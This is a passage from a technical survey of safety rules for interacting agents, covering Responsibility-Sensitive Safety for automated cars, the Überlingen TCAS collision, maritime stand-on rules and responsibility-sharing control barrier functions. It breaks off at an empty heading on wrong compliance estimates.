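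UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to pass a test made up of a family of scripted cut-ins, which Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*. Passing is evidence that a vehicle can handle drivers who cut in like that, but not evidence of how two automated vehicles will behave when they react to each other.

### When the car ahead brakes harder than assumed

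Suppose the rear car has left the 69.9 m gap and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. The front car now stops in 45 m instead of 56.25 m, which leaves the rear car 11.25 m less room to stop. The rear car responds exactly as the rules require and brakes at 4 m/s². It still hits the front car at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h), about 5.6 seconds after the front car started to brake and 2.6 seconds after it stopped.

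| Front car's actual braking | Gap the rear car needs | Impact speed if it left 69.9 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 m/s² | 69.9 m | No crash |
| 9 m/s² | 76.1 m | 7.1 m/s |
| 10 m/s² | 81.1 m | 9.5 m/s |
| 12 m/s² | 88.6 m | 12.2 m/s |
| Stops dead | 126.1 m | 21.2 m/s |

Small errors in the limit matter a lot because the impact speed grows with the square root of the missing distance. If the gap is one metre too short, the cars collide at 2.8 m/s. The rear car may avoid the crash by braking harder than 4 m/s², but the proof assumes only this required minimum.

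Under RSS, the front car broke the rules, so a driver who brakes at 10 m/s² to avoid hitting a child becomes a non-compliant party. Manufacturers could build the limit into the brakes, but Koopman and colleagues object that too strict a limit would lengthen stopping distances and cause other crashes. Sometimes nobody breaks a rule, as in two cases they mention, where a boulder falls onto the road and stops the front car, or ice suddenly forms under the rear one.

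Koopman and colleagues propose using different limits in different conditions. They would split a car's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive, into many small regions, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, and prove safety separately in each. For two cars at 25 m/s with a response time of 0.5 s, the required gap is 40.5 m if the front car brakes at up to 1 g and the rear car manages at least 0.6 g. If the rear car may be on ice and the front car on a good surface, the gap can reach 727 m. The proposal makes the car more useful, but the assumption is no more certain to hold, because the proof holds within each region and the car may have picked the wrong one.

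A car's own response time can change too. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, consider cars that send some of their computing to a server over a wireless link, which slows their response. Their system recalculates the RSS distance for the longer response time and returns to on-board computing when the gap gets too small. In the 69.9 m example, an extra 0.1 s of response time adds about 4.6 m.

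### Same rules, different numbers

Both cars in the crash at 9.5 m/s may have followed their makers' versions of the rules, if the front car's maker used a limit of 10 m/s² and the rear car's maker used 8 m/s². A proof that every car follows RSS is therefore incomplete unless it also states that the cars use compatible parameter values. Li and colleagues note that IEEE 2846 does not guarantee that vehicles conforming to it are safe with one another.

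Developers can keep their designs secret and test them separately against published reference vehicles, but two cars that are each safe with the reference car can be unsafe with each other. In one driving example, this happens even though all the cars travel in one lane at the same speed and with the same gap, and differ only in how hard they brake and how quickly they react.

For example, suppose cars travel at 30 m/s with 30 m gaps, and the reference car brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.3 s. Car A brakes at 8 m/s² after 0.5 s, and car B at 6 m/s² after 0.8 s. Each can follow the reference car, or drive ahead of it, without a crash. But if A brakes with B behind it, B needs 99 m to stop and has only 86 m, so it hits A at about 12 m/s.

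Li and colleagues derive a stricter test. A car passes if it brakes no harder than the hardest-braking reference car and needs no more distance to stop than the slowest-stopping one. A car that needs more distance than that can still pass if it could safely follow a car braking as hard as the model allows. Cars that pass are safe with one another even if nobody has tested them together. With the single reference car above, A fails because it brakes too hard and B because it takes too long to stop. If the regulator adds A to the reference cars, A passes and all other cars must be ready for its harder braking. Publishing more reference cars can therefore allow more designs, because it settles which convention everyone must follow.

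The problem also arises outside braking. Li and colleagues simulate warehouse robots with 256 rules for when to yield. Only 38 of these rules work when every robot follows the same one, and no group of more than five rules works together. Robots that yield to the left inevitably collide with robots that yield to the right.

### How often human drivers break the assumed rules

Human drivers often follow more closely than these rules allow. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) applies formal rules to public recordings of German and Chinese traffic. With a reaction time of 1 s, German drivers were below the safe distance about 8% of the time. In both countries, roughly a quarter of lane changes left an unsafe gap to the car behind. An earlier analysis that left out the reaction time found far fewer distance violations.

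*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measures how well drivers kept a three-second distance rule, using 14.3 million data points from Waymo's Open Motion dataset. The average score was 0.867, where 1 is full compliance. More than half of the drivers kept the rule strictly, and few scored below 0.4. Some of the worst scores come from errors in the data, such as vehicles that appear to overlap.

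Under either of two sets of RSS parameters, a driver who follows at the average highway interval behind a car of the same speed is closer than the RSS distance. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) gives a mean following time of 1.42 s on highways. At 30 m/s that is about 43 m, far below the RSS distance of 69.9 m. Other parameters narrow the difference. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses a response time of 0.6 s, acceleration of 5 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. These values roughly reproduce a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading in km/h. At 100 km/h they give an RSS distance of about 48 m, while a car travels about 39 m in 1.42 s.

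These figures show how often drivers follow too closely or cut in, but not how often a front car brakes harder than 8 m/s², the breach that invalidates the rear car's safety proof. The lane-change figure matters most for an automated car that keeps its distance, because a cut-in can put it in a dangerous situation it did nothing to create.

One alternative is to replace the fixed limits with probabilities. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021) tests common models of uncertainty on highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. The models fail to capture human behaviour when the permitted probability of error is 10⁻⁸ or smaller, the range that matters for safety. Another is to infer the limits from how each road user has been moving, as *SafeCast* (2025) does to make its forecasts more realistic and less cautious. Inferred limits suit forecasting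 better than proof, because a driver who has braked gently so far may still brake hard in an emergency.

### Pedestrians and hidden road users

RSS treats pedestrians much like cars, with routes, priorities and limits on how they move. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car has priority and may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is already too close to stop, the car is not responsible for the collision.

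Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a pedestrian who is standing still has a response time of 0.5 s and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s². The pedestrian can move 0.5 m before stopping again, so a car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. For someone running at 10 km/h, they give a distance of roughly 15 m, although the same parameters give only about 5 m. If a car enters the runner's path from farther away than this distance and the runner doesn't stop, the runner is responsible.

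These rules do not hold for a small child. A child running at 3 m/s crosses the half-metre in less than 0.2 s, before a car with a 0.3 s response time begins to brake. The all-comply guarantee then gives no protection, and only a no-fault guarantee remains.

Road users hidden from the car raise a similar problem. If a car had to assume that every hidden spot contained a vehicle at the worst possible speed, it could never pull out of a junction beside a building. RSS therefore lets the car assume that hidden road users move no faster than a limit, which depends on the place and on who has priority. The car may also ignore situations that could arise only if somebody had already broken the rules. The speed limit for hidden road users also applies to a child behind a parked car, so the car may assume that the child won't dash out.

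On highways, assuming that other drivers follow the rules can lead to a crash. Suppose that a car follows another at a safe distance, and the car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. To be sure of stopping in time, the following car would need a gap equal to its full braking distance, which is 45 m at 30 m/s even if it brakes at 10 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this requirement because ordinary drivers keep much smaller gaps. They let the follower assume that the car ahead is keeping its own safe distance. If it isn't, the follower may hit the stationary vehicle despite having complied throughout, and they accept that there may be no one who is clearly responsible.

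Koopman and colleagues agree that cars cannot treat every parked vehicle as if it hid a child, because traffic would stop. They suggest that a car should adjust its speed to the evidence. The risk is low in the middle of the night and higher when children are nearby, and a ball rolling into the street calls for very low speed. Slowing down helps protect even a child who doesn't know the rules. A car that responds in 0.3 s and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within 10 m from about 28 km/h, and within 5 m from about 19 km/h.

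### The dispute over "provably safe" cars

In 2024, these gaps led to an argument on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety. David Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* argued that sceptics underrate the idea of provably safe AI, and gave driving as an example. His plan combined verified basic software, measured failure rates for sensors, and RSS as the definition of safe driving. Simple, provable code would block any output from the driving AI that broke the rules. He originally wrote that cars following the rules would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong.

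A commenter named Oliver called this obviously false, because the road might be slipperier than the system estimates, the system might misread the layout, or an obstacle might force cars off the marked road. He also wrongly claimed that RSS doesn't mention pedestrians. When others corrected him, he replied that the paper's treatment is cursory and basically assumes that pedestrians follow RSS too. His main objection was that the proof describes a very simplified world, and that the whole difficulty is in applying it to real roads.

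Manheim answered that safety among many parties means that each party follows rules that minimise foreseeable danger. It can't mean that no harm ever occurs. He considered slippery roads a matter for ordinary engineering analysis, and pointed out that RSS requires cars to brake for pedestrians who enter the road at a safe distance, even if the pedestrians lack priority. But he accepted that his wording was wrong, changed "have" accidents to "cause" accidents, and listed exclusions, including pedestrians who jump out where there is no crossing.

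Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, raised a different objection. A car must recognise when it faces something unfamiliar, and he thinks nobody can guarantee that it will. Besides other cars, it has to predict the behaviour of toddlers, dogs, deer, kangaroos and new kinds of personal vehicle. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". He suggested the label "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that is proved only if the proof's assumptions hold, and proposed measuring progress by how much those assumptions shrink. Manheim renamed his own post accordingly. He agreed with the general claim but denied that it affects the narrower aim of building cars that don't cause accidents.

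The correction settles part of the dispute. Manheim was defending a no-fault guarantee, and Oliver was right that the original sentence described a stronger one. Dietterich's objection applies to the no-fault guarantee too, because a car that doesn't recognise a toddler can't apply the rule for pedestrians.

Oliver also claimed that a car could drive recklessly near pedestrians and still comply with RSS if the assumptions about them were inaccurate. Manheim cited the 50 cm circle in reply, but a car that holds a steady line 60 cm from a standing child stays outside that circle at any speed, which supports Oliver's claim. A regulator could choose a larger circle. Its radius would have to be about 11 m to allow for a child who runs at 3 m/s until a car travelling at 50 km/h has stopped, if the car responds in 0.3 s and brakes at 4 m/s².

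## Responding when another party breaks the rules

A guarantee that assumes every party complies no longer holds once one party breaks a rule, but the harm has usually not happened yet, and the other parties may still be able to prevent it. A few rule systems therefore state what a compliant party must do after another party's breach. These provisions are hard to write because the compliant party has to act without knowing what the offender will do next, and its own sudden movement may endanger someone who has done nothing wrong.

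### The duty to evade

Suppose a car drifts out of its lane towards a neighbour that is holding a steady line. Under the basic proper response of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the drifting car must stop its sideways movement, and the neighbour need only avoid moving towards it. If the drifting car does not stop, it can hit the neighbour even though the neighbour has done everything the basic response requires.

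Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore add a duty to evade. It applies when the situation is dangerous, the other car has failed to make its own proper response, and a legal escape exists. The car looks for an escape in three steps:

1. It predicts that the offender will carry on as now, with the same acceleration lengthwise and sideways. If the offender is braking, the car predicts that it will brake to a stop and stay there.
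2. It searches for a manoeuvre that avoids the offender on this predicted path. Within a fixed planning time, the manoeuvre must also end the dangerous situation between the two cars. The neighbour in the example could brake, move away, or do both.
3. It rejects any manoeuvre that breaks a duty to someone else. The first movement must satisfy the basic proper response towards every other road user. The whole manoeuvre must stay within fixed limits on acceleration, and the car may not brake harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$, the hardest braking that a follower has to expect.

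If any manoeuvre passes, the car must carry out one that does. Its basic duties still apply during the manoeuvre, and they can change as the cars move.

Lemma 5, the theorem that there are no collisions if all cars comply, still holds with the extra duty. No car triggers the duty if everyone complies. If a car does trigger it, the evading car still meets its basic duties, which are all the proof uses. The cap on braking is needed because a compliant follower leaves only enough room for braking up to that limit, and an evading car that braked harder could cause a second crash.

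The RSS duty doesn't guarantee that a car can avoid a collision. A boxed-in car may have no legal manoeuvre, and the offender may not behave as the car predicted. RSS also doesn't require a car to keep an escape route open in advance, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to avoid a duty so broad that cars would always have to drive extremely slowly.

### Full braking when the car ahead brakes too hard

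In the earlier crash, the two cars were travelling at 30 m/s, 69.9 m apart. The front car braked at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, and the rear car made only the basic proper response, braking at 4 m/s². The duty to evade requires the rear car to do more, because the front car has broken its braking limit and the rear car can legally avoid the crash.

Full braking at 8 m/s² is legal because it equals the limit. The rear car covers 9.1 m while it reacts and 58.5 m while it brakes, 67.6 m in all. The front car stops 114.9 m ahead of the rear car's starting point, so the rear car stops with about 47 m to spare. Any braking above about 4.4 m/s² would have been enough to avoid a collision.

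The rear car would avoid a collision by braking fully even if the front car stopped instantly, with 2.3 m to spare. For this pair of cars, the rear car's safety therefore no longer depends on the front car's braking limit. It still depends on the rear car reacting within 0.3 s and on a road surface that allows braking at 8 m/s².

The rear car has this reserve because its gap allows for gentle braking and it can brake much harder. A designer can instead use the stronger brakes to shorten the gap. If the rear car's required braking is 7 m/s², the safe distance falls to 19.7 m. If the front car then brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car cannot stop in time even at 8 m/s² and hits the stationary front car at about 7 m/s.

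The rule also has a gap in that case. If the rear car cannot steer away either, no legal manoeuvre avoids the collision, so the duty to evade does not apply. The rear car may then brake at only the required 7 m/s², and the cars meet at a closing speed of about 11 m/s. Full braking would have made the crash much milder, but RSS requires extra effort only where it avoids the crash.

Under RSS, the rear car may brake at 8 m/s² even if another driver is following it too closely, because keeping a safe distance is the follower's duty. The informal rule requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so "without causing another one". In the formal version, this means without breaking a duty, so a manoeuvre that RSS allows can still end with a car being hit from behind.

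### What a logic of duties adds

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Logics commonly used to verify software can state that something always happens, but they cannot easily express what an agent should do once an obligation has been broken. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) applies a deontic logic to RSS. In its model, each action leaves open a set of possible futures, and each future has a value. An action is optimal unless some other action is better whatever the other agents do. An agent ought to ensure something if every optimal action guarantees it.

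One formal analysis of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) leaves out the rule on evading crashes as "too vague for formalization". The rule's one-sentence wording is vague, but RSS also defines the duty through the cars' positions and accelerations, which the analysis deliberately ignores. Its results on the other rules still show how another party's conduct changes a driver's duties.

Another driver may make a collision inevitable. If the rule against hitting the car in front means "ensure that there is no such collision", nobody can then fulfil it, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) that the obligation lapses at that moment. If the rule instead means "do not deliberately bring about a collision", it stays in force but requires nothing, because an agent brings something about deliberately only if it could have done otherwise. Neither wording requires a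 driver to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The logic could produce such a duty only if the designer gave futures with milder crashes a higher value.

Suppose the right-of-way rule is "do not proceed unless everyone else has given way", and a car slides into a junction on a wet road. The car can't stop, so it can satisfy the rule only by making everyone else give way, which it doesn't control. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace this rule with a duty on each car not to proceed unless it has been given the right of way, and a duty on the group to give someone the right of way.

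Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also criticise RSS for checking cars only in pairs. A driver who brakes repeatedly may make the car behind do the same, until a third car runs into the second. RSS does not hold the first driver responsible for accidents between two other cars, so they argue that its rules permit cars to facilitate such accidents. Their formula does not cover this example, because it describes a car whose action makes the accident certain, and here the third driver could have kept a longer gap. The example still shows what a pairwise check misses, and a car that brakes hard to escape an offender can set off the same chain.

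The logic can also generate new duties after a breach. In one model, a car ought to stay behind a slower vehicle. If it pulls out into the oncoming lane anyway, it ought to return within two time steps, and nobody has to write that duty separately. But an existing duty can lapse after a breach, even when the agent could still fulfill it. *Algorithmic Ethics* gives an example in which an agent ought to ensure that something eventually happens, fails to do so now, and could still do it at the next moment, but no longer has the duty. Anyone who relies on an offender's remaining duties should therefore state them explicitly.

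### Ships: hold course, then may act, then must act

The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea set out such duties in words. When two power-driven ships are on crossing courses, the one with the other on its right-hand (starboard) side must keep out of the way. The other ship is called the stand-on vessel, and Rule 17, as given in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, sets out its duties in stages:

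- At first it must keep its course and speed.
- Once it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking appropriate action, it may manoeuvre to avoid a collision.
- Once the ships are so close that the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone, it must take whatever action will best help to avoid one.

When a ship has a duty to hold its course, the other ship relies on it to do so. Practical Boat Owner's *Stand-on vessel* explains that a steady course makes the ship easy to avoid, whereas a collision could result if both ships turned. Evading early can therefore itself be a breach. RSS similarly allows a car to evade only after the other car has failed to respond properly.

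Rule 17 also accounts for an offender that starts to comply late. A stand-on vessel that uses its permission to act should not, if circumstances allow, turn left (to port) for a ship on its own left side. The other ship would normally comply by turning right and passing behind it, so a left turn could bring the two together. Under the rule, the other ship must still keep out of the way throughout.

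The last stage requires more than RSS does, since the ship must act to "best aid to avoid collision" even if no manoeuvre is sure to work. But Rule 17 gives no distances or times, and no theorem accompanies it. During the middle stage, the stand-on vessel may either hold its course or turn, so a ship that gives way late cannot be sure which it will do. Another rule reduces this uncertainty by requiring course changes large enough for the other ship to notice, where circumstances allow.

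### Aircraft: the Überlingen collision

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby aircraft. If a collision threatens, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate their advisories, directing one crew to climb and the other to descend. This works well if both crews obey.

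On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were both flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Germany's air accident investigation bureau reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly |
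| 21:34:56 | TCAS: descend | TCAS: climb. The crew starts to descend |
| 21:34:58 | Crew starts to descend | |
| 21:35:03 | | Controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: increase descent | |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: increase climb |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know that the Boeing was descending too. Its crew reported the descent 13 seconds before the collision.

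The Tupolev crew broke the TCAS rule by obeying the controller instead. BFU lists the crew's descent against the advisory and the controller's late reaction as immediate causes. It also blames the TCAS regulations for being incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright writes in *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* that US rules told pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, while international rules did not address which to follow. He adds that two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board had almost collided in nearly identical circumstances in January 2001.

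The accident shows that compliance by one party can be worse than compliance by neither. The aircraft would have moved apart if both crews had followed TCAS. They would also have missed each other if both crews had ignored it, with the Boeing staying level and the Tupolev descending as it did, because the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below. They collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. As the gap closed, TCAS issued a command for the Boeing to descend faster, which was the wrong direction because the Tupolev was also descending.

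According to investigators quoted by FlightGlobal, the version in use, TCAS II Version 7, provided only one procedure after an advisory, which was to follow it. The system could reverse an advisory in some encounters, but it didn't do so here. Version 7.1, standardised in 2008, has better reversal logic. It monitors whether each aircraft is following its advisory. If one is moving the wrong way, the system can reverse the other's instruction and change the first aircraft's to match. In an encounter like Überlingen, that would mean telling the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend.

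Like the RSS prediction, this logic relies on what the offender is doing instead of what it should be doing. It can help only if the reversal comes early enough and the compliant crew follows it. Because it changes both aircraft's instructions, it also reduces the risk that the offender obeys its original advisory late and again moves in the same direction as the other aircraft.

### Dropping the broken assumption for one party

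RSS predicts a single future path for an offender, so its evasive plan is not guaranteed to be safe if the offender does something else. A more cautious method drops only the broken assumption, and only for that offender. The agent then recomputes everywhere the offender could go and looks for a plan that avoids that whole region. This method fits the online check used for legal safety, which already computes a region for each road user from the traffic rules that apply to that user.

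A car is travelling at 30 m/s, and the cars around it assume that it will brake at no more than 8 m/s² and accelerate at no more than 2 m/s². In two seconds it will be between 44 and 64 m ahead of where it is now. If it then brakes at 10 m/s², the other cars can no longer rely on the limit of 8, so they replace it with an estimate of what the car can physically do, say 12 m/s². The range becomes 36 to 64 m. If they assume no braking limit at all, they must allow for the car stopping instantly, and the range becomes 0 to 64 m. The ranges for the other cars stay 20 m wide.

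If the agent finds a plan that avoids the larger region, its safety no longer depends on the offender following the rule it broke. The guarantee still depends on the other parties following the rules, and on any remaining assumption about the offender, such as the physical limit of 12 m/s². Dropping the assumptions for everyone would make the guarantee stronger, but the agent would then be in the position of the boxed-in car, for which no plan is safe.

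Sometimes no safe plan exists, because the agent chose its present position while it still assumed the offender would follow the rules, and the new region may already cover every way out. In the example, full braking keeps the rear car safe even if the front car stops dead when the gap is 69.9 m, but not when it is 19.7 m. Verification can therefore guarantee recovery from a breach only if someone checked in advance that the agent leaves enough room for it. Otherwise, it can only show that the old guarantee no longer holds.

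The agent must also decide how many of its assumptions about the other party to drop. A driver who brakes too hard may still stop at red lights, but one who crosses a solid line at high speed may be about to break other rules too. To decide, the agent must infer whether that party will follow the remaining rules.

Connected vehicles, which tell one another their plans, face a similar choice, because a vehicle may have to abandon its plan for a jaywalker or a breakdown. In *Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety Rules*, Khayatian, Mehrabian and colleagues build RSS rules into the vehicles' planning so that safety doesn't depend on others carrying out their announced plans. In their experiments, a vehicle did not cause an accident no matter when the others slowed or stopped, which supports a guarantee that a vehicle won't be at fault. They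 also had to add a way to detect and resolve deadlocks, in which vehicles all wait for one another.

### How much non-compliance a controller can absorb

In some systems, an agent needs active help from its neighbours, and a neighbour may help too little. Butler and Paré (2024), in *Resilience to Non-Compliance in Coupled Cooperating Systems*, calculate how large a shortfall in help an agent can absorb. They illustrate the method with an epidemic spreading between connected places, such as towns. Each town aims to keep its share of infected people below a limit, but infections in other towns push that share up.

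Each agent has a safety function that is positive while it is within its limit and negative once it has crossed it. The agent must keep this function from falling too fast as the limit approaches. Engineers call this a control barrier function. Because neighbours affect the agent, the condition includes their actions as well as its own:

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,u_j + c_i(u_i) \ge 0$$

Here $u_j$ is neighbour $j$'s action and $a_{ij}$ measures how that action affects agent $i$'s safety. The term $c_i(u_i)$ covers the agent's own action and everything else that affects its safety. The agent computes its capability, the largest value of $c_i$ it can achieve. If that isn't enough, it asks its neighbours to make up the difference, and they negotiate until each has accepted a share.

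Neighbours may then deliver less than they accepted. Call the total shortfall $|e_i|$. A neighbour that does more than its share can offset one that does less, because the method adds them up. Butler and Paré prove that the agent can still meet its own safety condition if

$$|e_i| \le \epsilon_i,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ represents the gap between what the agent could really do for itself and what it told its neighbours it could do. An agent that has understated its capability has asked for more help than it needs, so it has something in reserve.

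The size of the reserve depends on two settings that control how early the agent reacts as it nears its limit. With small values, it reacts early, reports less than its real capability and keeps a reserve. When the settings are above a certain threshold, the reported and real capabilities are the same, and the agent cannot absorb any shortfall. The bound applies to only one state of the system at a time, so the agent has to recompute it as conditions change. Calculating the two capabilities directly gives a more reliable number than the printed formula for $\epsilon_i$, which omits some terms that appear in the paper's definition of capability.

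The simulation has three towns with infection limits of 10%, 12% and 18%. Each town can raise its recovery rate by up to 0.75 until time 10, when the maximum drops to 0.6. Once the first town reaches its 10% limit, its maximum effort can keep infections from rising further only if the infected shares in the other two towns add up to no more than about 27%, or 20% after the drop. Those towns' limits allow a total of 30%, so the first town needs them to keep infections lower than their own limits require.

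Butler and Paré ran the simulation with two sets of settings. With large values, the first town crossed its limit after the drop. With small values, it had asked for more help earlier and stayed within its limit throughout. The result matches the theorem, but it comes from a single small example. The disturbance also weakened every town at once, including the first, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of one neighbour failing to do what it promised.

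The reserve burdens the neighbours. If every agent understates what it can do, each asks the others for more help than it needs, and some may run short while the agents that asked leave their own resources unused. Designers therefore have to weigh the chance that a neighbour will fail against the burden on neighbours that don't. The inequality holds whatever the reason for a shortfall, but a malicious neighbour could also lie about its needs during the negotiation. Butler and Paré assume that all agents cooperate and leave malicious ones to future work.

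## Acting without knowing who complies

The responses described so far start once an agent can see that another party has broken a rule. But an agent often has to commit to an action before the other party has either followed or broken the rules. Three gaps in its knowledge matter then, and each affects a guarantee differently.

- The agent may not know whether the other party will comply. An all-comply guarantee is still true, but the agent can't tell whether it applies. It must either work with a probability or drop the assumption and look for a one-sided guarantee.
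- The agent may not know which rules the other party follows. Both parties can then keep their own rules and still collide, like the warehouse robots that yield to opposite sides. The agent may not even know its own duty. Ozay defines a responsible lane change as one that leaves every affected car able to stay safe, and a driver who doesn't know what the car behind needs cannot check this.
- The agent may not know whether the other party knows that it complies. If both comply, the safety guarantee holds, but the other party may wait for no reason or swerve to avoid a danger that doesn't exist. The usual loss is progress.

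### The crossing decision

Two cars approach a crossing. Going first saves an agent a delay worth *d*. If it goes and the other car doesn't yield, the crash costs *L*. Let *p* be the probability that the other car yields. Waiting costs *d* for certain, and going costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so going is worthwhile only if

$$(1-p)L < d, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 1-\frac{d}{L}.$$

If waiting delays the agent by one second and a crash is as bad as losing 1,000 seconds, the agent should go only when the probability *p* that the other driver yields exceeds 0.999. With a driver who yields 99 times in 100, going loses 10 seconds on average and waiting loses one. An agent would have to see about 3,000 encounters without a failure to yield to be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 0.999. It can't learn that much from one approaching stranger, so most of its confidence has to come from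 records of many similar drivers.

If the agent edges forward and can still stop safely when the other car keeps coming, a failed attempt adds a little time *c* to the original delay *d*. Edging forward is then worthwhile if the probability *p* that the other car yields is greater than *c*/(*c* + *d*), which is only one half when *c* and *d* are equal.

Doubt about compliance can also leave two compliant agents stuck. Suppose car A has priority over car B, and each puts the probability that the other will follow the rules at 0.99. A waits because 0.99 is below the 0.999 threshold. B waits because the rules require it to, and because it doubts that A would stay still if B moved. Priority permits A to go but doesn't oblige it to, so neither car has broken a rule, and the safety guarantee holds while neither moves. If A weighs one more second of waiting against the risk of going, it reaches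 the same decision every second. B's waiting is some evidence that it complies, but a driver about to break the rule might also pause first.

An agent that adds up the whole delay does better, because it goes once it expects to wait more than ten seconds. If neither car has priority, though, two identical agents reach that point together and both set off. They need a way to break the tie, such as a fixed rule or a random choice. If each edges forward with probability one half in every round, there is a one-half chance per round that exactly one moves, so the chance that they are still stuck after ten rounds is about one in 1,000. This works only if both can safely edge forward at once.

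### Estimating compliance from behaviour

Several methods estimate compliance from how the other party moves. Many of them build on the control barrier function from the epidemic example. Its usual condition is $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$, where *h* is the safety margin and $\dot h$ is its rate of change. A larger α lets an agent use up its margin faster.

A trust-weighted control barrier function adjusts α for each neighbour. *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou, 2022) covers robots that don't know whether a neighbour is cooperating, ignoring them, or trying to hit them. Each robot scores its neighbours between −1 and 1, based on how much room a neighbour's movement leaves before the robot runs out of safe actions, and whether the neighbour turns away from its own direct route in a way that makes a collision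 less likely. A high score raises α and a low score reduces it. In a simulation with one pursuer and two robots that ignored everyone, three robots using this method stayed close to their planned paths and reached their targets. With α fixed at 0.8, they strayed from those paths and did not arrive.

A responsibility-aware control barrier function divides the work of staying safe. Let $e_i$ be the effect of car *i*'s action on $\dot h$, and let *s* be the slack, meaning the rate at which the margin may shrink plus any change that happens without either car acting. Two cars are safe if $e_1 + e_2 + s \ge 0$. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, split this into one condition per car:

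$$e_i + \tfrac{1}{2}s \ge \gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_1+\gamma_2 \ge 0.$$

Car *i* does more than half the work if $\gamma_i$ is positive and less than half if it is negative. Adding the two conditions gives the joint condition, which proves safety if both cars do their share.

Cosner and colleagues learned the shares of responsibility from recorded driving in Boston. Their model gives a car more responsibility for the car ahead than for the car behind, as most drivers would expect. They then tested three rules in 120 simulated ten-second scenarios, using a controller they had deliberately tuned to accelerate too readily.

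| Rule | Scenarios with a safety violation | Recorded human driving that breaks the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume the worst of others | 0.83% | 44.0% |
| Split the work evenly | 2.50% | 8.1% |
| Learned shares | 0.83% | 9.5% |

The worst-case rule rules out 44% of ordinary driving, and cars that followed it covered about 6% less distance than cars using learned shares. The safety column is weaker evidence because the difference is between one scenario in 120 and three.

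A single share of responsibility per situation can't represent a driver who might do either of two things. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, therefore estimate a probability distribution over shares. Their model assumes that each car would drive at 10 m/s if it were alone. A safety filter then finds the smallest changes that keep every pair of cars apart. Each car has a weight that sets how much its changes count, so a car with a low weight gives way more. A neural network takes up to three seconds of movement by up to six cars as input and generates many plausible sets of weights.

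Nobody can observe these weights, so Remy and colleagues trained the network to reproduce the accelerations that drivers chose. They used five minutes of drone recordings of one intersection and checked its predictions one second ahead.

| Prediction method | Average position error | Predictions that miss by over 1 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every car drives as if alone | 0.41 m | 49.3% |
| Responsibility model, five versions | 0.18–0.22 m | 8.7–10.1% |
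| Similar network without the safety filter | 0.14 m | 1.3% |

The responsibility model predicts less accurately than the plain network, but its output is easier to interpret. In one recorded case, a car approaches the intersection after another has arrived. The model first gives two likely outcomes, in which the later car either speeds up or slows down. As that car gets closer, the estimate shifts towards it giving way, as is customary. Most cars in the recordings drove at constant speed, and two of the five versions learned to weight everyone equally. One run takes about 0.46 s, longer than the 0.3 s response time in the earlier braking examples. A model that misses by a metre in 9% of cases can help a car to plan, but the crossing decision above requires a chance of error below 0.1%.

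An agent can also act to test how others respond. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) simulates a car that accelerates briefly on a ramp, watches how drivers on the main road respond and merges ahead of a more cautious one. When every driver is aggressive, the car keeps slowing down before it merges. *TGLD* (2025), a lane-change method, uses a driver's acceleration to estimate how much the driver trusts the automated car, which bears on whether the driver knows that the car complies.

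### When the estimate is wrong

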